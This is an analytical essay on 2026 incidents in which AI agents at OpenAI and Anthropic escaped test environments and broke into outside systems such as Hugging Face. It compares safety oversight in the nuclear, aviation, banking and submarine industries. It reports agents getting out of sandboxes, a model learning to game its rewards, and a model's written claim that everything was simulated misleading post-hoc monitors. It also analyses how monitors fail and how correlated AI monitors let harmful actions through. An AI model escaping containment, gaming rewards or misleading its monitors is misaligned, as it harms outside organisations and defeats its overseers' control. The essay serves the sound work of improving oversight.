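OpenAI shut down the research model involved on 23 July, and two days later it stopped all training and use of that model and others derived from it. In August it paused some training for two weeks. Anthropic paused some of its training for several weeks, the second of the leading developers to disclose such a pause, according to Nolan (2026). OpenAI later paused training of its most capable models again, after agents reached more outside systems, and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

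The most useful change at OpenAI is that staff are now expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert about it is false. The alerts come from monitoring software that now examines agents' written reasoning and actions in more of the company's training and testing, and the most severe ones page staff at any hour. On 27 June, a test continued because nobody thought it had to stop, whereas under the new rule, uncertainty about an alert should be enough reason to stop a test.

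The rule has a weakness. Suppose, for illustration, that one severe alert in 50 is real. A tired responder who marks every alert as false will be right 98 per cent of the time and never delay a colleague's experiment. Anthropic has already had a milder version of this problem. Its monitors flagged some faulty training tasks, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms, so models continued to train on those tasks. Planting fake incidents among the alerts would let a company measure how often its responders dismiss real ones.

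OpenAI also plans to define what behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can pause work, notify victims or approve a restart. It had an incident response plan before July, so the promise to clarify these powers suggests they were not clear enough when staff restarted the tests.

Anthropic's changes deal more with contractors. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking to:

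- verify before each test that the environment is sealed
- confirm that the task is possible to complete
- state which systems the model may and may not touch
- monitor the test live and stop it if the model goes beyond those limits.

Anthropic applies the same practices to its own tests. It has also built software that blocks suspicious actions before they take effect and alerts a person.

Anthropic tested its new monitors on the three main incidents. The live blocking software reliably caught such behaviour. Separate monitors that examine a model's reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 incident because they relied on the model's written claim that everything was simulated. Anthropic's staff had made a similar mistake in July. A control that relies on claims from the model it is checking has the same flaw as an audit that relies on management's claims. Anthropic found this flaw only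 because it tested the control on a real failure.

The investigations continued into the autumn. METR agreed to spend at least eight weeks on Anthropic's four incidents, with access to employees who may share confidential information. These terms are much better than those for its six-day investigation at OpenAI or its review of Anthropic's August Risk Report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, relied solely on Anthropic's own document, and the company had the right to veto publication. The company made no redactions, and METR expects future work to have different terms.

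By early October, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on having its models search about 50 petabytes of records for other incidents. On 5 November Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, promised further steps to strengthen its safety and security practices in the coming weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The companies must also meet the December deadlines in the White House accord.

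METR wants all developers to keep systematic logs of such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. The Decoder reported that METR had already documented dozens more across the major AI companies. Anthropic could have learned of the risk in its test environments from a shared log before OpenAI's failure became public, if companies had reported near misses as well as successful break-ins.

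### Safety cases before training

In September OpenAI proposed that developers make a safety case before a large training run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea of making one before training predates the incidents. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, which includes training, as well as to deploy.

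The developer of the computer-operating model might claim that its agents can't cause serious harm outside the company during training. It would have to support this with evidence for several smaller claims:

- The training environment has no route to the internet. As evidence, a team that didn't build the environment spent two weeks trying to find one.
- If an agent does get out, someone will notice. As evidence, monitors caught 48 of 50 staged escapes.
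- Staff can stop the run quickly. As evidence, they did so within 20 minutes in three unannounced drills, one of them at night.

A critic can challenge each claim separately. She might point out that each of the 50 staged escapes involved one agent, while the training run will use thousands that could cooperate. The developer would then have to run new tests or narrow its claim before training began.

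A safety case written in June would probably not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in by itself, because OpenAI believed its test environment was isolated and the agents got out through previously unknown flaws. The case would have helped more on 5 July, when staff learned that agents had taken control of an internal service, which would have shown that one of its central claims was false. If the company's rules had suspended the run until the safety case was repaired, OpenAI could not have restarted it on 7 July just by fixing the particular flaw.

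That depends on who has to approve the repaired case. If the research team writes it and the head of research accepts it, a safety case can become another document a company produces before doing what it had already planned. OpenAI's proposal also concerns large training runs, but the agents that entered Hugging Face were taking a test. A rule limited to large runs would miss small experiments with dangerous models. Even a request for public statistics can go wrong, as it did in the Medicare break-in.

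### Outside their remit, or working late

The risk functions may have failed in these incidents because nobody had given them responsibility for training and testing. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* supports this explanation. Its risk assessments apply to models deployed externally, and only "in some cases" to internal use, where a model might get around oversight. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal prototype. OpenAI had also focused its monitoring of agents' reasoning more on employees' coding work with them than on research.

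In April, months before its disclosure, Anthropic reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. "What this work missed was evaluations," it wrote afterwards, above all those run by third parties. Anthropic had the money, the staff and the willingness to delay products, but still overlooked the evaluations in which its models were breaking into other companies' systems.

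Training itself was part of someone's remit at Anthropic. In February the company discarded three days of training after noticing that a model had learned to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of them as faulty. These are the company's own accounts, but they describe staff stopping work before any known harm to outsiders. The gap in responsibility was therefore narrower than "testing and training", which makes it easier to close.

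The disclosures and pauses can also be read as signs that the functions worked, though late. OpenAI identified its agents' role within a day of the alert on 19 July and disclosed it the next day. Anthropic searched its records without waiting for a complaint, published an unflattering correction, and invited METR to investigate. Both companies interrupted training while competing with each other. Many of the 100 or more organisations that OpenAI notified might otherwise never have learned what had happened.

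These actions deserve credit as incident response, but they are weaker evidence that either company can prevent harm. OpenAI had three chances to stop before anyone attacked Hugging Face, and it resumed testing two days after the third. The long pauses came after the incidents were public, when continuing would have been embarrassing as well as dangerous. The 29-day delay over Medicare suggests that the response was also slower without public pressure.

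The first reading explains Anthropic's failure better than OpenAI's. Anthropic mostly did not look at its contractor's tests, so extending its staff's responsibilities to those tests should help. At OpenAI, the staff who handled alerts did look, but they treated the agents' behaviour as a fault in a piece of software, fixed the software, and let the work continue. Wider responsibilities would not have changed that decision without a rule that the tests stay off until someone outside the research team understood why the agents kept trying to get out.

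## Which lessons carry over from banks, reactors and aircraft

Older industries often require approval from someone outside the operating team before dangerous work restarts, and many researchers want AI developers to do the same. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy "the most direct parallel" to frontier AI, since both could cause a catastrophe. Other researchers draw on aviation, medicines and finance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of this literature, describes the work on domestic safety rules as "quite optimistic" that AI regulation can build on proven frameworks.

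The argument is that these industries set up risk, compliance and audit functions and became safer, so AI developers that do the same should become safer too. It rests on five assumptions:

- The functions reduced harm in the older industries.
- Staff can estimate a danger before it causes damage.
- An outside authority supports them when managers resist.
- The company would bear enough of the loss to want them to succeed.
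- They can keep pace with the technology they check.

### What the nuclear industry did after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. The main consequences were financial rather than radiological, according to *Nuclear Transition*, a law review article. Utilities concluded that one badly run plant could ruin them all. Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, told other executives that each of them was "a hostage of every other licensee" (Taylor and Wolak, 2012, *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*). Another utility executive, Bill Lee, said the companies had learned from the accident that complying with regulations "did not necessarily mean safety", according to the industry newsletter NEI Insight (1999).

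In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. An inspection team has about 20 members, some on loan from other companies, and spends five or six weeks on each inspection, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report*. INPO visits each site every two years. Some inspectors run similar reactors themselves, so a plant manager can't easily dismiss them as outsiders who don't understand the work.

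INPO gives each plant a report card and recommendations, and relies mostly on peer pressure to get results. Owners also have a financial reason to cooperate, because they must belong to INPO to buy cover from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the plant owners own (Trout 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*). INPO's inspections influence the premiums. In one case INPO passed damaging information about a plant owner to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the owner's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

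American reactors produced less than half of their maximum possible output in the early 1970s and almost 91 per cent in 2010, according to Taylor and Wolak. The United States has had no major nuclear accident since Three Mile Island.

It is hard to tell how much credit INPO deserves. Output began to rise before INPO existed, and the increase has several competing explanations. The federal government also reformed its rules between 1979 and 1985, and *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* credits those reforms with helping to make the industry safer. Every American plant joined INPO, so researchers have no uninspected plants for comparison. In 2009 the industry told the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee that radiation from commercial plants had not injured any member of the public in over 50 years, but INPO did not exist for the first 20 of those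 years.

Airlines improved even more. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling reported in 2011 that major airline accidents had fallen from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, while the number of flights grew at least tenfold. The risk per flight fell by a factor of roughly 30 or more. Better engines and navigation contributed to this, as did better oversight. These figures predate the 737 MAX crashes. For banks, Ellul and Yerramilli's study found that those with strong risk functions tended to have lower risk, but it could not establish the cause. The older industries became safer, but nobody can say how much of the improvement came from their internal risk and compliance functions.

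Peer inspection is still worth copying, because a team that finds a faulty alarm has done something useful whatever INPO's overall effect. Oil & Gas Journal doubted that it would suit offshore drilling, because there are many companies, drilling methods vary, and executives worry about antitrust law and trade secrets. Frontier AI has far fewer companies, but the worries about antitrust and secrets apply at least as strongly. A Google engineer who spent six weeks inside OpenAI would learn things useful to Google. A neutral body could instead employ people who recently worked at a developer and require them to wait a year before joining a rival. Trout sees the beginnings of such a body in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, but thinks it is still very far from being one.

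### Estimating a danger that has no history

Suppose a reactor has two backup pumps, and records from thousands of similar pumps show that one start in 1,000 fails. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail in one start out of a million. An engineer can make that estimate before the plant has any operating history, because similar pumps have already been used elsewhere.

A new AI model has abilities that no earlier model had, so its developer has no past records of them. A second copy of the model is a poor backup, since an instruction that makes one copy fail will probably make the other fail too. Ziosi and colleagues report that there is no stable scientific consensus about frontier AI and that attempts to apply established risk methods to it remain limited.

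Insurers have reacted cautiously to generative AI. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for it in general liability policies across 49 US states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Trout's case studies suggest that insurers can usually price dangers they have identified, even rare ones, but struggle to price those nobody has thought of.

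However, reactor regulators did not start with good estimates either. *Nuclear Power Regulation* says that when the American government set up its regulatory system, it had no feasible way to calculate a plant's overall safety. Early rules therefore focused on individual parts of a plant that officials could specify and check.

The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, is the best example of safety work that doesn't depend on estimating a probability. Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost about one submarine every three years outside combat, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling. In 1963 a faulty pipe joint flooded the engine room of the USS Thresher, and all 129 people on board died. Within 54 days the Navy set up SUBSAFE, which aimed only to keep the hull watertight and the systems for recovering from flooding in working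 order. By 2011 the Navy had lost no submarine certified under the programme.

SUBSAFE requires documented evidence that designs, materials, construction and tests meet the requirements. It also lets the managers responsible for cost and schedule choose only among designs that a technical authority has approved, and a separate safety authority enforces compliance.

A developer could adopt two equally narrow aims, keeping agents inside their test environment and being able to stop them if they get out. The head of research would then be allowed to use only environments that a separate group had approved, and would need evidence for each connection to the outside world. This would have addressed the weaknesses behind the break-ins of 2026 more directly than another estimate of how likely they were. A test environment would still be less reliable than a submarine's hull, because an agent may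 search for the one gap that nobody checked, unlike seawater, which presses equally on every joint.

Near-miss reporting also works without a loss history, and it gradually creates one. If developers shared every case in which an agent got past a barrier, they could eventually estimate how often each kind of barrier fails. They still couldn't calculate the chance of a catastrophe from those records, so they shouldn't base a release decision on a single estimate of that chance.

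### When managers resist

At the largest American banks, government examiners work on site all year. If a chief executive overrules the risk officer, an examiner may read about it in the minutes and ask why. Nuclear regulation is stricter, because a company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to run a reactor, and the NRC can revoke it. In 2012 the NRC had about 4,000 employees and a $1 billion budget, according to Taylor and Wolak.

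The "heightened standards" for large American banks show how a regulator can support a risk function in particular. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, began demanding stronger risk management from the largest ones in 2010. In 2014 it turned these demands into formal guidelines that set minimum standards for how a bank governs risk and how its board oversees that work (OCC, 2025). These banks must have a risk function that is independent of the business units, a written statement of how much risk they will take, and a procedure for responding when they exceed their limits. The OCC issued the guidelines under a power that Congress gave it in 1991, so banks can't treat them as advice.

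A regulator can also reduce the number of companies it holds to such standards. In December 2025 the OCC proposed raising the asset threshold from $50 billion to $700 billion, which would cut the number of covered banks from 38 to 8, according to KPMG's *OCC Heightened Standards* (2026). The OCC could still include a smaller bank if its operations were especially complex or risky.

AI regulators can demand information and impose fines, and the European Commission can restrict a model. But no developer needs a licence to train or release one, and no government examiner works permanently inside a developer. The closest equivalent is METR's team at Anthropic, which is there by invitation. A risk officer at a bank can warn her chief executive that the examiners will object, but the same warning carries much less weight at an AI developer.

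A regulator may also fail to act. In 2006 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York did not object when Citigroup built up hidden risks, though it had the power to do so, according to Taylor and Wolak. Ten months before Silicon Valley Bank failed, supervisors knew that its risk management was ineffective. By contrast, INPO, the US nuclear industry's own safety body, began without any law requiring it.

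But INPO had a regulator to turn to when peer pressure failed. The oil industry shows what can happen when government oversight is weak. Its trade association wrote voluntary safety standards and spent years lobbying against a rule requiring companies to run complete safety management systems. The government announced such a requirement only after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling concluded that industry self-policing can usefully supplement government oversight but not replace it.

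AI developers can use contracts to give outside evaluators part of a bank examiner's role. Anthropic and OpenAI already have outside evaluators working inside them, and could let these evaluators report serious problems directly to a regulator. The company could then no longer keep a disagreement with the evaluators private by redacting their report. This arrangement would be less secure than a legal requirement, because the company could end the contract.

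### Who would pay for a catastrophe

A company may reject a control that society badly needs, even if it calculates correctly. In this invented example, a developer can spend $5 billion a year on a control that cuts the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent. The catastrophe would cost the world $10 trillion, so the control is worth

(0.002 − 0.001) × $10 trillion = $10 billion a year

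to society, twice what it costs. But the developer can't lose more than it has. If the whole company is worth $1 trillion, the control saves its owners only

(0.002 − 0.001) × $1 trillion = $1 billion a year.

Buying the control would leave them $4 billion a year worse off. It would pay for itself only if the company stood to lose at least $5 trillion.

The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in the 1980s as the judgment-proof problem. A person or company is judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages a court would award, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful. Trout cites strong evidence of the effect from studies of environmental damage. He also describes a partial offset identified by the economist T. Randolph Beard. If a company goes bankrupt, the money it spent on precautions would have gone to its victims anyway, so precautions cost it slightly less than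 they appear to. In the example, the offset is worth $5 million a year (0.001 × $5 billion), which is too small to matter.

Compulsory insurance, the usual remedy, would not give the developer enough financial reason to adopt the control. An insurer that could see the control working would charge a lower premium, so the developer would benefit every year even if the catastrophe never happened. But Trout estimates that commercial insurers would cover at most about $20 billion for one company. The control would reduce expected claims on such a policy by $20 million a year (0.001 × $20 billion), which is too little to justify spending $5 billion.

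Anthropic said in its IPO filing that covering a catastrophic AI incident may be beyond the capacity or expertise of any single insurer, and possibly of the whole industry, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. OpenAI had only about $300 million of insurance for AI risks in October 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*.

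Trout doubts that limited assets are the main reason developers neglect catastrophes. He thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. Anthropic held about $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June 2026, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, so it could now pay that much. But his thought experiment concerns losses that insurers could cover, and no developer could pay for a $10 trillion catastrophe.

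Trout considers competition at least as important. Customers notice frequent faults, such as made-up facts, so companies have a commercial reason to fix them. Customers can't see that a developer has made a rare disaster less likely, and a start-up may worry more about falling behind its rivals than about an accident that will probably never happen. Suppose the control in the example also delays launches and sends $3 billion of sales a year to a rival. Society loses little, since customers still get a model, but the control now costs the developer $8 billion a year instead of $5 billion.

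Anthropic's filing reflects this pressure. According to Mowshowitz, the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI, and it will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. According to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*, the company also told investors it can't guarantee that other developers will adopt similar safeguards.

American nuclear utilities had less to gain by taking risks because government agencies regulated their revenues, according to Taylor and Wolak. The public could also shut down the whole industry after an accident, because other power stations can replace reactors. Banks have less to fear from a public backlash because the economy needs them. So far AI developers look more like banks. Four months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, investors valued Anthropic at more than a trillion dollars. We can't yet say that an accident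 at one AI developer would threaten the others, though one that killed many people might.

Developers have a stronger incentive to adopt controls that also prevent ordinary accidents. If the $5 billion control also saved the developer $4 billion a year in lawsuits, outages and lost customers, it would pay for itself. A well-sealed test environment may qualify, because even a minor break-in is expensive and embarrassing. Developers therefore have a selfish reason to adopt many practices from older industries. Controls that help only in a catastrophe need to be required by law or by an agreement that also binds competitors.

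Trout proposes a law that would require the main developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through an insurer they own together. Each would then pay for the others' accidents and have a reason to inspect them. He works for a company that underwrites AI insurance, though it did not fund his research. His plan would not make a $10 trillion loss insurable, but it could give rivals a reason to share safety research and check one another's judgement. If five developers each had a 5 per cent chance of honestly mistaking a dangerous model for a safe one, the chance that at least one of them would release it is

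1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.23,

or nearly one in four.

The nuclear precedent for shared liability is mixed. Since 1975 American law has made reactor owners help pay for a serious accident at any plant, but they founded INPO only after Three Mile Island. The blogger Devanney argues that the accident made them realise they were insuring one another. The law may have attracted little attention before then because owners would pay only after an accident. AI developers would be more likely to notice an annual premium.

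### Faster releases and automated controls

INPO inspects nuclear plants every two years, and reactors change slowly. When Taylor and Wolak wrote in 2012, the United States had completed no new reactor since 1996. If a major AI model appears every 110 days, six or seven will come out between inspections on that schedule. Anthropic has told investors that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

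Some controls in older industries do keep up with rapid change, however. Banks compare a trading desk's positions, which change by the minute, with limits every day. The Navy has to maintain a submarine's SUBSAFE certification throughout the vessel's life. A developer could apply to its own approvals the rule that Brundage and colleagues propose for outside audits, so that a new model, tool or internet connection would suspend an approval until someone had checked the change. Rules about who can stop a release also don't go out of date when the model changes.

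The amount of activity to check is a harder problem. Suppose a developer's agents take a million actions a day and software flags 1 per cent of them as suspicious. If one person can review 100 cases a day, the developer needs 100 reviewers. Developers therefore increasingly use AI models to monitor other AI models, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have used models to search old records for incidents.

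Banks automated many of their controls long ago, but a program that compares a trader's position with a limit has nothing in common with the trader. An AI monitor, by contrast, may come from the same company as the agent it monitors and share much of its training. If two monitors each miss 5 per cent of harmful actions and their mistakes are independent, about 25 of every 10,000 harmful actions will get past both (10,000 × 0.05 × 0.05). If the second monitor is a copy of the first and makes the same mistakes, 500 will get past.

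The problem could grow as models help build their successors. According to CBS News, Anthropic warned in its filing that a flaw could pass from one model to the next and be hard to detect. AI models had already made simpler mistakes in the company's search for break-ins and in its tests of new monitors.

A developer can make shared mistakes less likely by adding a monitor from a different company. Someone who doesn't run the monitors still has to test them, but the random sampling that auditors use to find missing paperwork works badly for this. If one in 10,000 of the actions a monitor clears is harmful, a random sample of 300 cleared actions will contain no harmful actions 97 per cent of the time (0.9999³⁰⁰).

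Auditors learn much more from staged violations. If they have agents attempt 300 forbidden actions in a sealed copy of the system, a monitor that misses 5 per cent will miss about 15 of them. They should use new tests for each release, because a model trained on the old ones may recognise them.
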